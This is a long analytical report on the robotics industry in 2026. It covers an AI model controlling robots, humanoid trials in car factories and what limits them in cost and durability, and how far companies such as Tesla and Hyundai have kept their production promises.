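The samples are small, but the difference between the first row and the last is too large to be chance. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes an independent test with a similar result, in which Astra put a block in a bowl 19 times out of 20 but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice. Putting something in a bowl allows centimeters of error, while a plug has to meet the socket at the right angle and with the right force. Astra works mainly from camera images, which give it little information about force.

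Astra moved a camera to get a better view, which robots trained on human demonstrations rarely do. When it had to put a flower in a vase, its gripper blocked the camera's view of the opening. On a robot with two arms, it moved the free arm until that arm's camera could see the vase, then put the flower in. People who teleoperate a robot usually watch it from the side, so their recordings contain few examples of this.

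Results have also improved quickly. The robotics company XDOF tested models on 16 tasks using real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each task. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6%, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model tied a knot. It also spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts. XDOF expects the test to become too easy for models soon.

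### Slow decisions and borrowed movements

Astra's most obvious weakness is its slowness. In the Nvidia study, each decision took 18.56 seconds on average, and a successful attempt used about $36 of computing. Such delays are workable in a simulation that can pause while the model computes, but not on a moving conveyor belt. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a team at the Chinese robot company Galbot needed 250 calls to Astra to control 30 seconds of a simulated robot's walking. The calls averaged 39.86 seconds each, or about two and three quarter hours in total. None of the five attempts reached the end of the course.

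Faster computers and smaller models should reduce that delay. Mistakes also have more serious consequences in the real world than in a simulation. In one simulated test, the robot knocked over a cup, set it upright and went on pouring, but the spilled liquid was still on the table. Allowing ten times as many steps can't undo the spill, and on a real robot each extra attempt could also damage the machine or something near it.

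Many of the best results come from pairing Astra with a model trained on robot recordings. The Galbot team gave Astra proposed movements from one such model, π0.5, and let it accept or correct them. On ten RoboDojo tasks, the pair succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts (48%) and Astra alone in 13 (26%). In published results, π0.5 alone succeeded about 16% of the time. About 86% of the pair's movements came unchanged from π0.5. Astra mainly helped by choosing the right object, fixing a bad approach or continuing after a failure.

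Adding the specialist model did not help on easier tasks. In ten RoboLab tasks, mostly with a single arm, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts alone and in 46 with the specialist. A specialist model seems to be useful when its training recordings resemble the task and the movement is difficult. *VICTR* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, finding that Astra was already good at planning but robot-specific models were still better at physical execution.

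Inserting plugs is the clearest example. Nvidia trained a robot to insert cables by letting it practice on the real machine, and it succeeded 94% of the time, while Astra had failed in all 11 of its attempts. The robots and plugs were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, has praised Astra and said his biggest mistake was believing too little in AI, but he still said assembly work gets stuck in the last few millimeters.

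### Why OpenAI moved its robot researchers

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had moved its robot researchers into its main research group. It had also moved the team's hardware and applied staff to the part of the company that builds products. Chinese reports called the team 166 days old, counting from Sam Altman's public announcement on 31 May, but OpenAI had been rebuilding it since 2024.

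OpenAI described the move as a way to speed up its robot work. At the start of the year, its researchers expected to make progress through models like Sora, which has to capture something of how objects move to generate realistic video. Then Astra turned out to control robots without that step. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI probably sees robotics as "no longer a special problem".

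A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI was cutting costs. It was losing billions of dollars a quarter, was preparing for a possible stock market listing and had told its staff to drop side projects. Sora was among the projects it cut. Altman had also been thinking about the cost of robots before Astra existed. In May The Wall Street Journal reported that he had considered moving robotics and consumer hardware into separate companies with their own investors, a plan he did not carry out.

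The order of events favors OpenAI's account, up to a point. In March 2026, already under pressure to cut costs, OpenAI leased 200,000 square feet in the San Francisco Bay Area for robotics, according to *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026). Its advertised robotics jobs rose from 11 in May to 27 in September, some at salaries of up to $500,000. A company that mainly wanted to save money on robots would be unlikely to expand like this. But then the evidence about Astra changed, between September and November. Several of the jobs were still on OpenAI's website the day after the news, though this supports its account less, since leaving an advertisement up costs almost nothing.

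Cost may have mattered indirectly. When OpenAI cut Sora, the approach to robotics that its researchers had favored in January lost its main product, leaving the general-purpose model as the obvious alternative. Cost would also explain why OpenAI did not keep a specialist team in case Astra's successors stop improving at handling plugs and cloth.

The new arrangement also has a technical drawback. Adcock left the partnership because he thought robot AI and robot hardware belonged together, and OpenAI has now put its own researchers and hardware engineers in different parts of the company. In *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, O’Shei (2026) reports a related objection from the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake. He says companies with robots on factory floors gather data specific to each site that general datasets can't reproduce.

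OpenAI has not said what will happen to the San Francisco data lab, and that decision would reveal more than its statement did. If general-purpose models have made robot recordings unnecessary, OpenAI has no reason to keep paying the lab's 100 or so collectors, so keeping them would presumably mean it still expects to need what they record. Google and Nvidia both use general-purpose models for planning and continue to train separate ones for movement.

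## Hands, wear and cost: humanoids on car assembly lines

A better AI model can help a robot choose the right part, but the robot's hands still have to pick up and fit parts thousands of times a week without breaking, and the robot has to cost less than a worker. Carmakers have tested humanoids more publicly than any other industry. In November 2026 the Chinese magazine Caixin reported that carmakers were scaling back their humanoid trials on assembly lines. The evidence from individual factories is more mixed, since some robots moved to other jobs and others were still improving a few months earlier.

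### Why carmakers wanted humanoids

Machines already do almost all the stamping, welding and painting in a car plant. Final assembly, in which workers fit wiring, seats and trim into the painted body, still depends on people. An and colleagues write that carmakers faced unpredictable demand and high labor costs, and hoped humanoids would be a workforce they could easily move between jobs.

Ordinary industrial robots are not very flexible, because engineers program them for one situation. Lu Peng, who directs final assembly technology at the Chinese carmaker FAW, told Gasgoo that they also have to work in enclosed areas or slow down near people. Refitting them is expensive. Cang Yu, a vice president at the robot maker Galbot, gave the example of battery packs that have the same specification but carry labels in different places for different carmakers. A supplier may still be paying for one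 refit when the next model arrives.

Robot makers saw a huge market in car factories. Wan Xin, the head of strategy at UQI, a logistics company that UBTECH co-founded, expected carmakers in China to need at least 750,000 humanoids within three to five years. His estimate assumes that humanoids would replace 15% of the more than 5 million people who work in car manufacturing there. UBTECH sells humanoids and would benefit from that demand.

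Carmakers also hoped to sell humanoids themselves. Their industry was doing badly, with an average profit margin of 3.3% in China in the first nine months of 2026, according to TMTPost's *车企造机器人，鸿沟比想象的大*. About 20 carmakers had invested in humanoids by September (陈 2026, *Automobilhersteller steigen in die Robotik ein*). They expected to reuse their car parts. Dongfeng's chief engineer for intelligent technology said that sensors, chips and controllers might cost his company a fifth of what a technology firm pays. A trial on a carmaker's own line could be worth running even if the robot saved no labor, because it tested a future product.

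### What the trials found

According to an AI-generated summary that Caixin attaches to the article by An and colleagues, BMW, Geely, Xiaomi, Changan and GAC had all taken their trial humanoids off production lines because of high cost, low efficiency, poor accuracy and rapid wear. Caixin labels the summary "for reference only", and other evidence only partly supports it.

| Carmaker | Robot's job | Duration | Speed | Success rate | Outcome |
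|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW, in the US | Loading sheet metal for welding | 10 or 11 months, with about 1,250 hours of work | Required cycle of 84 seconds | Target above 99%, result unpublished | Robots retired; a newer model began a different job |
| Xiaomi | Fitting nuts; sorting parts | From March 2026, still there in September | 76-second line pace at the nut station | 98% for nuts and 90% for sorting in July | Removed, according to Caixin |
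| Geely | Various jobs by UBTECH robots | In plants in May 2026 | About half of human output, by one estimate for UBTECH's robots | – | Removed, according to Caixin |
| Changan | Factory deployment announced | – | – | – | Removed, according to Caixin |
| GAC | Factory deployment announced | – | – | – | Removed, according to Caixin, but GAC planned a new deployment in June 2026 |

BMW ran the best-documented trial, at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. After a short test in 2024, which BMW Group described as successful, it put the humanoid Figure 02 to work in the body shop in 2025. The robot took three sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where ordinary robots welded them. It had 37 seconds to load all three, and about two seconds to set the parts down within 5 mm of the right position. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*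 reports that the robot worked ten-hour shifts Monday to Friday, loaded more than 90,000 parts and helped build more than 30,000 cars.

At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about 25 working weeks, so regular production took up roughly half of the 11 months. The 90,000 parts make 30,000 full loads, or an average of one every 150 seconds. That is much slower than one every 84 seconds, although the line may not have needed parts any faster.

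Figure wanted the robot to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, with no human interventions during a shift. Assembly Magazine noted that the company shared no data on how well the robots met these goals. The trial is good evidence that a humanoid can do a repetitive job for months, but weak evidence about its accuracy or how much human help it needed. It also took place in a highly automated part of the plant, which BMW Group chose because workers there already had experience with new technology. The results are weak evidence of how humanoids would perform in final assembly, the area that had made them attractive to carmakers.

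Figure 02 did leave the line, but Figure was retiring the whole model at the time. In June 2026 BMW announced that Figure 03, its replacement, would start work at the same plant (Torka, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*). Figure 03's job is sequencing, which is taking mixed parts out of containers and arranging them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. BMW also started a pilot in Leipzig that month, using Hexagon's wheeled robots for battery assembly and component making, according to dpa-AFX's *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026). BMW finished one pilot and began two more, so "trial withdrawn" is a poor description of its case.

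Xiaomi has published the most useful numbers. In March 2026 its humanoid fitted self-tapping nuts for three hours without help, succeeding 90.2% of the time while keeping up with a line that moved every 76 seconds. By July its success rate was 98%, compared with about 99% for people. At that pace the line handles about 47 cars an hour, so if the success rate counts each car once, the robot's failures fell from four or five an hour to about one. A person would fail about once every two hours.

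Longer jobs went much worse. The head of Xiaomi's robot team gave the following speeds, according to Huxiu's *造车的人，造手机的人，和造机器人的人* (2026):

- On tasks of 3 to 5 seconds, the robot worked at 70% to 80% of human speed.
- On tasks of 30 to 60 seconds, it worked at 60% to 70%.
- On tasks of more than a minute, it worked at about 30%.

These were all clearly defined jobs at fixed stations, so the robot would probably do worse on more varied work. Many final assembly jobs, such as threading a wire harness (a bundle of cables) through the car body, combine several steps. Xiaomi was also testing its own robot in its own plant. Huxiu points out that a company can tolerate more mistakes in an internal trial than a paying customer would, and that no one is billed.

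Xiaomi's robot was still at work when Huxiu published its article on 24 September, seven weeks before Caixin's. Xiaomi may have taken it off the line between the two articles, or moved it from the nut station to sorting parts. The AI-generated summary could also be wrong.

Caixin is so far the only source for withdrawals at Geely, Changan and GAC. The head of Geely's smart manufacturing department praised ordinary industrial robots in an interview for the article, which suggests some disappointment with humanoids. It is less clear that GAC is retreating. On 25 June its robotics spin-off, Huilun, agreed to put its robots into one of GAC's own factories and to set up a production line for 10,000 humanoids, according to Sina Auto's *车企加码“造人* (2026). GAC could have dropped an earlier trial and still wanted to try again with its own robots.

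Several other plants were still using humanoids beside the assembly line. A plant of MHERO, Dongfeng's off-road brand, was routinely using them in September on a line that prepares parts for assembly, according to Gasgoo's *The Next Battle in Embodied Intelligence Is Not in the Robot Itself* (2026). Other machines there move the heavy frames, carry goods and do the precision work. The battery maker CATL has used Galbot's robots to pick and carry materials since March. These examples fit the shift toward simpler work that An and colleagues describe.

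Safety is another reason to keep humanoids away from a crowded line. Xu Xiaoshun, an engineer at the carmaker SAIC-GM, said a robot of more than 100 pounds toppling over was enough to make a safety engineer "break into a cold sweat" (Gasgoo, *SAIC-GM's Xu Xiaoshun*, 2026). He recommended wheeled humanoids as a transition. Honda's engineers had the same worry about ASIMO.

### Why hands are difficult

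Driving a car involves at most about six directions of movement, according to TMTPost, while one robot arm and hand have more than 20. Most of the motors, gears, sensors and wiring for the joints have to fit inside a forearm and hand about the size of a person's.

More joints also mean more error. If a shoulder joint is off by 0.1 degrees and the hand is 0.7 m away, the hand is about 1.2 mm out of place (0.7 m × 0.1 × π ÷ 180). If three or four joints err in the same direction, the combined error can use up most of the 5 mm that BMW's job allowed. A camera can correct much of this, but often not at the last moment, when the hand or the part blocks the view.

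At that point a person relies on touch. A robot also needs touch for jobs such as taking a soft cover out of a bin and putting it on a rack, an example from TMTPost. It could estimate its grip force from how hard its finger motors are working, but friction in the gears hides small changes. Fingertip sensors measure force more directly, but they are where the hand gets the most rubbing and knocks. Figure 03 has touch sensors in its hands and cameras in its palms, neither of which Figure listed for the robot that BMW used in 2025.

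Gears are another weak point. A motor small enough for a finger spins fast but has little turning force, so designers use gears to trade speed for force. With a ratio of 100 to 1, for example, the motor turns 25 times to bend a joint by 90 degrees. The last gear carries the whole load on a few tiny teeth and takes the shock whenever the hand bumps into something. As the teeth wear, the joint loosens, the finger no longer moves exactly as commanded, and the grip becomes less steady.

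This makes it harder for companies to reuse parts suppliers from other industries. Huxiu notes that phone-parts makers can quickly machine metal pieces for a robot, but a phone case never has to survive repeated impacts and constantly changing loads. Fast delivery of parts does not show that a joint made from them will last.

The covering on the fingers wears too. Robot hands need a soft surface to hold smooth objects, and the sharp edges of sheet metal can cut it. Human skin heals small cuts and constantly replaces its outer layer, but a cut in a robot's fingertip stays until a technician changes the part, and any sensor underneath may need replacing as well.

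At BMW, the forearm failed most often, although Figure reported few hardware failures in total. The forearm is cramped and gets hot, and the wrist has to move in three directions. In Figure 02, a circuit board in the forearm passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. In the new model, Figure removed that board and the moving cables, and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer. Connections were also a common failure in Honda's P2 almost 30 years earlier. Tesla has called the hand its main hardware problem.

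### How long a robot has to last

Zhou Jun, the head of smart manufacturing at Geely, told An and colleagues that an industrial arm that lifts 270 kg costs a fraction of what a humanoid does. He said it runs for an average of 80,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, or about nine to eleven years of nonstop work. Such an arm typically has only six joints, all large, and a simple tool on the end that workers can swap when it wears out.

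This average gives buyers a good idea of how often a line will stop, though an individual arm can develop a fault in less than nine years.

Nobody has run humanoids long enough to produce a comparable number. Even if Figure 02 had worked for 1,250 hours without a breakdown, engineers could be 95% confident only that its mean time between failures was above roughly 420 hours (a third of the running time). It did break down, so the true figure could be lower. Engineers can learn almost nothing about wear from Xiaomi's three-hour run in March.

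The difference matters most for the hands. Figure 02 handled about 72 parts an hour in the BMW trial. At that rate, 10,000 hours of work would require about 720,000 grips, eight times as many as in the whole trial.

### What one operation costs

A simple model shows how speed, wear and mistakes combine. The numbers in it are illustrative and do not come from any company.

cost per operation = (price ÷ working life + maintenance + supervision) ÷ operations per hour + failure rate × cost of a failure

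Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and lasts 10,000 hours, which comes to $10 per hour of work. Maintenance adds $3 an hour and a share of a supervisor's time adds $10, for a total of $23. If the robot does 30 operations an hour, each one costs $0.77. A worker who costs $40 an hour and does 60 operations an hour costs $0.67 per operation.

Now suppose each failure costs $5 to fix, and that the robot fails 2% of the time and the worker 1%. Failures then add $0.10 to the robot's cost and $0.05 to the worker's, for totals of $0.87 and $0.72, which makes the robot about a fifth more expensive.

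The table shows how far each number would have to change, on its own, for the robot to match the worker.

| What changes | In the example | Needed to match the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's speed | 30 operations an hour | 38 an hour, or about 62% of the worker's speed |
| Supervision | $10 an hour | $5.50 an hour |
| Robot's working life | 10,000 hours | About 18,200 hours |
| Robot's price | $100,000 | $55,000 |
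| Robot's failure rate | 2% | Not possible, since even a perfect robot costs $0.77 |
| Worker's cost | $40 an hour | $49 an hour |

Speed is the easiest change to make, because a faster robot spreads all of its hourly costs over more operations. The example robot needs to be only about a quarter faster to match the worker's cost per operation. Xiaomi's robot would already be fast enough on very short tasks. At 70% of human speed, the example robot would cost $0.65 per operation. At the 30% that Xiaomi reported for longer tasks, it would cost $1.38, nearly twice as much as the worker.

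Accuracy matters more if a mistake stops the line. If a failure costs $50 instead of $5, the robot costs $1.77 per operation and the worker $1.17, so the gap grows from 15 cents to 60. This is a good reason to move humanoids from the line to sorting parts, where mistakes are cheap because someone can fix them before the part reaches a car. A sorting robot that fails 10% of the time at $1 a failure loses no more money to mistakes than the example robot does, so Xiaomi's 90% success rate in sorting is less bad than it sounds.

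This assumes that the robot lasts 10,000 hours. If it lasted 5,000, it would have to work at about 90% of human speed to match the worker's cost. If it lasted only 500, the purchase price alone would be $200 an hour, and each operation would cost about $7.20, ten times as much as the worker's. No plausible gain in speed or accuracy would offset that.

However, a robot with a broken hand doesn't have to be scrapped. If a technician could replace a worn hand with a new one for $2,000 every 500 hours, this would add $4 an hour and bring the cost of an operation to $1.00. That is still too expensive, but a modest gain in speed could make up the difference. Cheap hands that are quick to replace could therefore be as useful as hands that last for years.

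A robot can also become obsolete before it wears out. If one $100,000 robot had done all the work at BMW and then been retired with the rest of the Figure 02 fleet, its purchase price would have come to $80 per hour of work.

Wages make a large difference too. If the worker cost $10 an hour, and supervision became cheaper by the same proportion, each operation would cost $0.22 by hand and $0.62 by robot. A robot that roughly breaks even in a high-wage American plant can be far too expensive where wages are lower. This may partly explain why Chinese carmakers were quicker to lose interest than BMW, although Caixin's account does not compare wages.

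Real prices have been falling toward the example's range. UBTECH reported that the average price of its Walker S2 had dropped from 700,000–800,000 yuan to 600,000 yuan, or about $85,000 at 7 yuan to the dollar, and that the robot's materials cost had fallen from about 350,000 yuan to 180,000 yuan. The company said the robot worked at 60% to 80% of a person's speed in some established jobs, which would be around break-even in the example.

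UBTECH's sales figures show that some factories want the robots. It sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, mostly for industrial work, and customers including BYD ordered again, which is a better sign than Pepper's renewal rate. But according to Huxiu, UBTECH's sales were less than a fifth of its planned capacity of 10,000 robots a year, and its unsold stock had grown by 71% in six months. Customers also owed it 2.2 billion yuan, about a third of which had been owed for more than a year. UBTECH carries much of the risk because it often charges customers for the robots' service instead of selling the machines outright. Factories may be less sure of the robots' value than the repeat orders suggest.

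### Atlas under Hyundai

Hyundai, which has its own car factories, took control of Boston Dynamics, the maker of the humanoid Atlas, in 2021. Atlas was then a hydraulic research robot, with joints driven by pumped fluid. Hydraulics gave it the power for backflips, but such systems are complicated and can leak, so they are a poor choice for a product. Boston Dynamics retired that version in April 2024, showed an all-electric successor a day later, and unveiled the production model in January 2026.

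The new Atlas can lift 110 pounds and reach 7.5 feet, according to *An Ex-Amazon AI Chief Will Now Lead Boston Dynamics* (Pearl, 2026). Outside experts estimate that it costs $130,000 to $140,000 to build, and that this could fall to $30,000 once the company has made 50,000 of them. In the cost model above, a price of $135,000 gives $0.98 per operation, compared with $0.72 for the worker. A price of $30,000 gives $0.63, so the lower price alone would make the robot cheaper than the worker, but only if the robot lasts 10,000 hours. At the rate of four a month that the news site Semafor reported in May 2026, building 50,000 robots would take more than 1,000 years.

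Hyundai has had to pay for all this. Boston Dynamics lost 1.7558 trillion won (about $1.3 billion) between 2021 and 2025, according to *보스턴다이나믹스 IPO 속도 조절…현대차, 아틀라스 '3만대 양산' 먼저* (송, 2026). That is more than the whole company's $1.1 billion valuation in the 2021 deal. It lost 528.4 billion won (roughly $390 million) in 2025 alone, whereas an analyst had put Honda's spending on robots at about $50 million a year. The comparison is loose because Boston Dynamics also makes a four-legged robot, Spot, and a warehouse robot, Stretch.

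Boston Dynamics could raise outside money by selling shares to the public, but that looks some way off. KSL's *IPO for humanoid robot maker Boston Dynamics unlikely in 2027, executive says* (2026) reports that a senior Hyundai executive told Reuters a 2027 listing "won't be easy", because Boston Dynamics was still losing money and had not yet deployed Atlas on a large scale. One analyst expected a listing in 2029 or 2030. Hyundai had never announced a date, so this is not strictly a delay.

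Hyundai increased its investment in Boston Dynamics in July 2026, announcing that it would buy SoftBank's remaining stake of roughly 10%. Media reports put the price at about 500 billion won, which implies a company value of 5 trillion won. Market estimates at the time ranged from 50 trillion to 100 trillion won. The two sides may have settled the price under older terms, so it doesn't prove that the market estimates were too high, but those estimates rest mostly on robots that Boston Dynamics has yet to build.

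Hyundai plans to put Atlas to work at its plant in Georgia from 2028. The robots will start with parts sequencing, the same kind of job that Figure 03 has at BMW, and move on to assembling parts from 2030. This order is cautious because it leaves the work that needs the best hands until last. Hyundai's production target of 30,000 robots a year is much bolder, at about 600 times the rate reported in May. Reuters gave 2028 as the date for a factory of that capacity, while 송 reports that Hyundai's chairman, Euisun Chung, spoke of reaching that output by 2030. Both could be right if Hyundai expects the factory to take two years to reach full production.

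Boston Dynamics will attempt this under new management. Its chief executive, Robert Playter, resigned in early 2026, and other senior managers left around then. In October the company appointed Rohit Prasad, who had led AI work at Amazon, including on Alexa. He has more experience with AI than with robots, so the choice suggests that Hyundai sees software as the main thing Atlas still lacks. Sony's cuts in 2006 also followed a change of chief executive, but Hyundai was increasing its stake in Boston Dynamics at the same time as this change.

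Boston Dynamics told investors that 25,000 of the 30,000 robots a year would go to the Hyundai group's own factories and only 5,000 to other buyers. Hyundai can therefore keep using Atlas even if it is slower and more expensive than people at first, and meanwhile find out how long the hands last. Sales to outside customers would be a better test of whether the robot is worth its price.

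## Promised dates and delivered robots

Hyundai's plan to build 30,000 Atlas robots a year is one of many promises with deadlines that humanoid makers have made since 2021. Companies whose deadlines have passed usually delivered late. Market analysts mostly made the opposite mistake and expected too few robots. Customers are buying tens of thousands of humanoids in 2026, but most are used for performances, data collection or research, and few do factory work.

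### Measuring a delay

The slippage factor is the actual wait for a robot, or the latest promised wait, divided by the wait first promised. Tesla has made enough dated claims about its humanoid, Optimus, to show how much the factor can vary. On 22 July 2024 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that Tesla would have useful humanoids in low production for its own use in 2025 and, "hopefully, high production for other companies in 2026".

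Tesla's deadline was 31 December 2026, 29 months after the post. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Musk postponed the first deliveries to other companies until around the end of 2027, 41 months after the post.

slippage factor = 41 ÷ 29 ≈ 1.4

This calculation favors Tesla in two ways. It sets the deadline at the last day of the year a company names. It also treats first deliveries as "high production", although Musk said in October that nobody should expect large sales in 2027 (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). If high production for other companies started at the end of 2028, the factor would be 53 ÷ 29, or about 1.8.

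The factor also depends on which claim is scored. In April 2024, Musk said that Tesla might sell Optimus outside the company by the end of 2025. Counted from that claim, the factor is 44 ÷ 20, or 2.2, for the same robot and the same delivery date. A company that keeps replacing its date can always point to a recent claim with a factor close to 1, so the earliest dated claim for a product is usually the fairest to score.

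The factor also cannot be calculated for a robot that never arrives. Alphabet, for example, closed Schaft before Schaft sold anything. An average that covers only surviving programs will therefore make the industry look more punctual than it is.

### Optimus from 2021 to 2026

Musk announced the robot in August 2021 at a Tesla event where a dancer in a robot costume stood in for it. He expected a prototype the next year, and Tesla showed one walking on stage on 30 September 2022. The prototype is the only promise in the table that Tesla clearly kept on time.

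| Claim | Promise | Result by early December 2026 | Slippage factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Prototype in 2022 | Shown in September 2022 | 0.8 |
| April 2022 | Production in 2023, if things went well | Early production at Fremont, October 2026 | 2.6 |
| September 2022 | Customers can order in three to five years | No orders open | Not yet due (September 2027) |
| April 2024 | Useful work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024 | No significant use as of January 2026 | At least 2.5 |
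| April 2024 | Possible outside sales by the end of 2025 | Now expected around the end of 2027 | 2.2 so far |
| July 2024 | High production for other companies in 2026 | First deliveries expected around the end of 2027 | 1.4 so far |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots built in 2025 | A few hundred shipped at most | Missed |
| January 2025 | Outside deliveries in the second half of 2026 | Now expected around the end of 2027 | 1.5 so far |
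| January 2026 | Sales to the public by the end of 2027 | Date unchanged | Not yet due |

Musk hedged many of these claims with words like "hopefully" and "maybe", and called his April 2024 dates guesses. He doubted that Tesla would build exactly 10,000 robots in 2025 but expected several thousand. The research firm Omdia counted a few hundred or fewer Tesla shipments that year, according to Fortune (2026). Omdia may have missed robots that Tesla built and kept, but it is unlikely to have missed thousands.

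At an event in October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests, but people controlled them remotely for much of the evening. In January 2026 Musk acknowledged that Tesla was not yet using the robots in its factories to any significant extent.

In April 2024, Tesla's target date for selling robots to outside customers was about 20 months away. In December 2026, it was still about 13 months away, so it had come seven months closer in 31 months. At that pace, sales would begin in 2031. This is probably too pessimistic, because Tesla kept its end-of-2027 target throughout 2026 and now has a production line.

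Tesla announced on 21 October 2026 that its line in Fremont, California, had produced its first robots of mass-production quality. The line occupies factory space where Tesla once built the Model S and Model X. Tesla designed it to make a million robots a year, a rate that Musk said would take at least a year to reach. At that rate, the line would take two and a half weeks to make roughly 50,000 humanoids, the number that analysts expect the whole industry to ship in 2026.

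Tesla has not published how many robots the line makes. 易 notes that Tesla still left the space for Optimus capacity blank in its quarterly report and gave no orders or revenue for the robot. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the slowest supplier limits production. Like Honda and Sony, Tesla funds its robots from its other businesses. Its operating profit fell 56% that quarter while its research spending rose 69%.

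On the same day's earnings call, Musk and a Tesla engineer described three unsolved problems:

- **Hands.** Musk called them the main issue because soft fingers have to survive constant wear. Tesla is also worried about the reliability of its custom gears.
- **Durability.** Tesla has to make sure the robot does not wear out after a month of use. Even if that month were nonstop work, it would come to only about 730 hours. A $100,000 robot that lasted 730 hours would cost $137 an hour before maintenance.
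- **AI.** Musk said the design of the AI still needed work. Tesla's cars collect driving data from their owners' trips, but Tesla has no such fleet of robots, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them to practice tasks in an "Optimus Academy".

The academy is an expensive way to address the shortage of robot data. If 10,000 robots each practiced for 5,000 hours a year, they would produce 50 million hours of data, about a hundred times the world's stock of high-quality recordings in early 2026. But much of that practice could be repetitive, and Tesla would have to build the robots before solving the durability problem. Tesla would also be its own biggest customer, so high production figures in 2027 would not be evidence that anyone else wanted the robot.

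Musk expected to solve all three problems around the end of 2027. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, he said a useful Optimus made at scale should arrive around the fourth quarter of 2027 and robots could enter homes in roughly a year, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). 每经网's *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (2026) reports that outside deliveries were still due around the end of 2027 and that Tesla had begun building a second, larger robot factory in Texas.

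These dates leave almost no room for testing. If Tesla fixes the hands around the end of 2027, it cannot have a year of evidence by then that they last. The home date looks least likely to be met, since Musk said in October that the first outside customers would be companies with dangerous or repetitive industrial work. He also predicted that Optimus could eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue, but gave no date.

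### Other companies' dates

Few other humanoid makers have made enough claims to have a record like Tesla's, and most of their dates are still in the future, so the table is mainly a list to check later.

| Who and when | Promise | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshi Doi, Sony, November 2000 | Most entertainment robots would be humanoids in about five years | About November 2005 | Missed; Sony ended QRIO two months after that date |
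| SoftBank, June 2014 | Pepper on sale in February 2015 | February 2015 | Arrived in June 2015, a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 |
| Yoshiike, Honda, March 2022 | Robots moving autonomously among people in 10 to 20 years or longer | 2032 at the earliest | Not yet due |
| Figure, 2025 | Capacity for 100,000 robots a year within four years | 2029 | Not yet due |
| 1X, October 2025 | First US deliveries of its home humanoid, NEO, in 2026 | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
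| XPeng, November 2025 | Mass production of its humanoid, IRON, by the end of 2026 | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
| UBTECH, 2026 | 5,000 Walker S robots shipped in 2026 | End of 2026 | Not yet due; 921 full-size humanoids sold by June |
| AgiBot | Yearly revenue above 10 billion yuan by 2027 | End of 2027 | Not yet due; nearly 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 |
| Hyundai, 2026 | 30,000 Atlas robots a year by 2030 | End of 2030 | Not yet due |

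Figure promised production capacity, which is easier to reach than sales. The startup opened a line in 2025 that could build 12,000 robots a year, according to Mizuho Bank (2026), but Omdia counted a few hundred or fewer Figure robots that year. Chinese carmaker XPeng could similarly keep its promise by starting mass production before it has many customers.

UBTECH's target is harder to meet. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) reports that the company raised its 2026 guidance for the Walker S from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. To reach 5,000, it would need to ship about 4,000 in the second half of the year.

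AgiBot's target is more achievable than it looks. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that the company's revenue was 1.05 billion yuan in all of 2025 and nearly twice that in the first half of 2026. If the second half only matches the first, AgiBot would need two and a half times its 2026 revenue in 2027 to meet the target, which is slower growth than it has now.

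So far, factors can be calculated only for SoftBank's and Tesla's promises, and two companies are a weak basis for correcting anyone else's date. As a rough guide, multiplying Hyundai's timeline by 1.5, counting from the start of 2026, would move its date for 30,000 robots a year from the end of 2030 to the middle of 2033. Hyundai has an advantage over the other two because it plans to buy most of the robots itself.

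### Forecasts that were too low

Morgan Stanley has twice raised its forecast of humanoid sales in China in 2026, from 14,000 to 28,000 and then to 50,000, according to an article on the Shanghai Stock Exchange website (2026). Chinese makers shipped more than 14,000 in the first half of the year. Some of those robots went abroad, but the first forecast was still clearly too low.

Forecasts from before the boom look even more cautious. In 2022, Goldman Sachs thought the world market might reach $6 billion in 10 to 15 years. Morgan Stanley now expects $2 billion in China alone in 2026 and $15 billion by 2030. In early 2024, Goldman Sachs forecast more than 250,000 shipments worldwide in 2030. If the industry ships 50,000 robots in 2026, it would have to grow only 50% a year to reach 250,000 by 2030. Counterpoint Research expects growth of 210% in 2026. The research firm IDC now forecasts more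 than 510,000 shipments in 2030 (IDC (2026)).

No two firms count the same number of robots.

| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 installed | Over 22,000 | Over 38,000 |
| IDC | Over 18,000 | Nearly 25,000 | – |
| Omdia | Over 13,000 | – | – |
| Smart Analytics Global | – | 19,100 | – |
| A Chinese industry alliance | – | Over 30,000, from Chinese makers alone | – |

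*Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports IDC's half-year figure, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports the alliance's. Different definitions probably explain some of the gap. Morgan Stanley, for example, leaves out prototypes, trials before an order and robots that a maker keeps. The alliance may also count more generously because it represents the industry. In all the counts, shipments have risen several times over in a year and China makes nearly all the robots.

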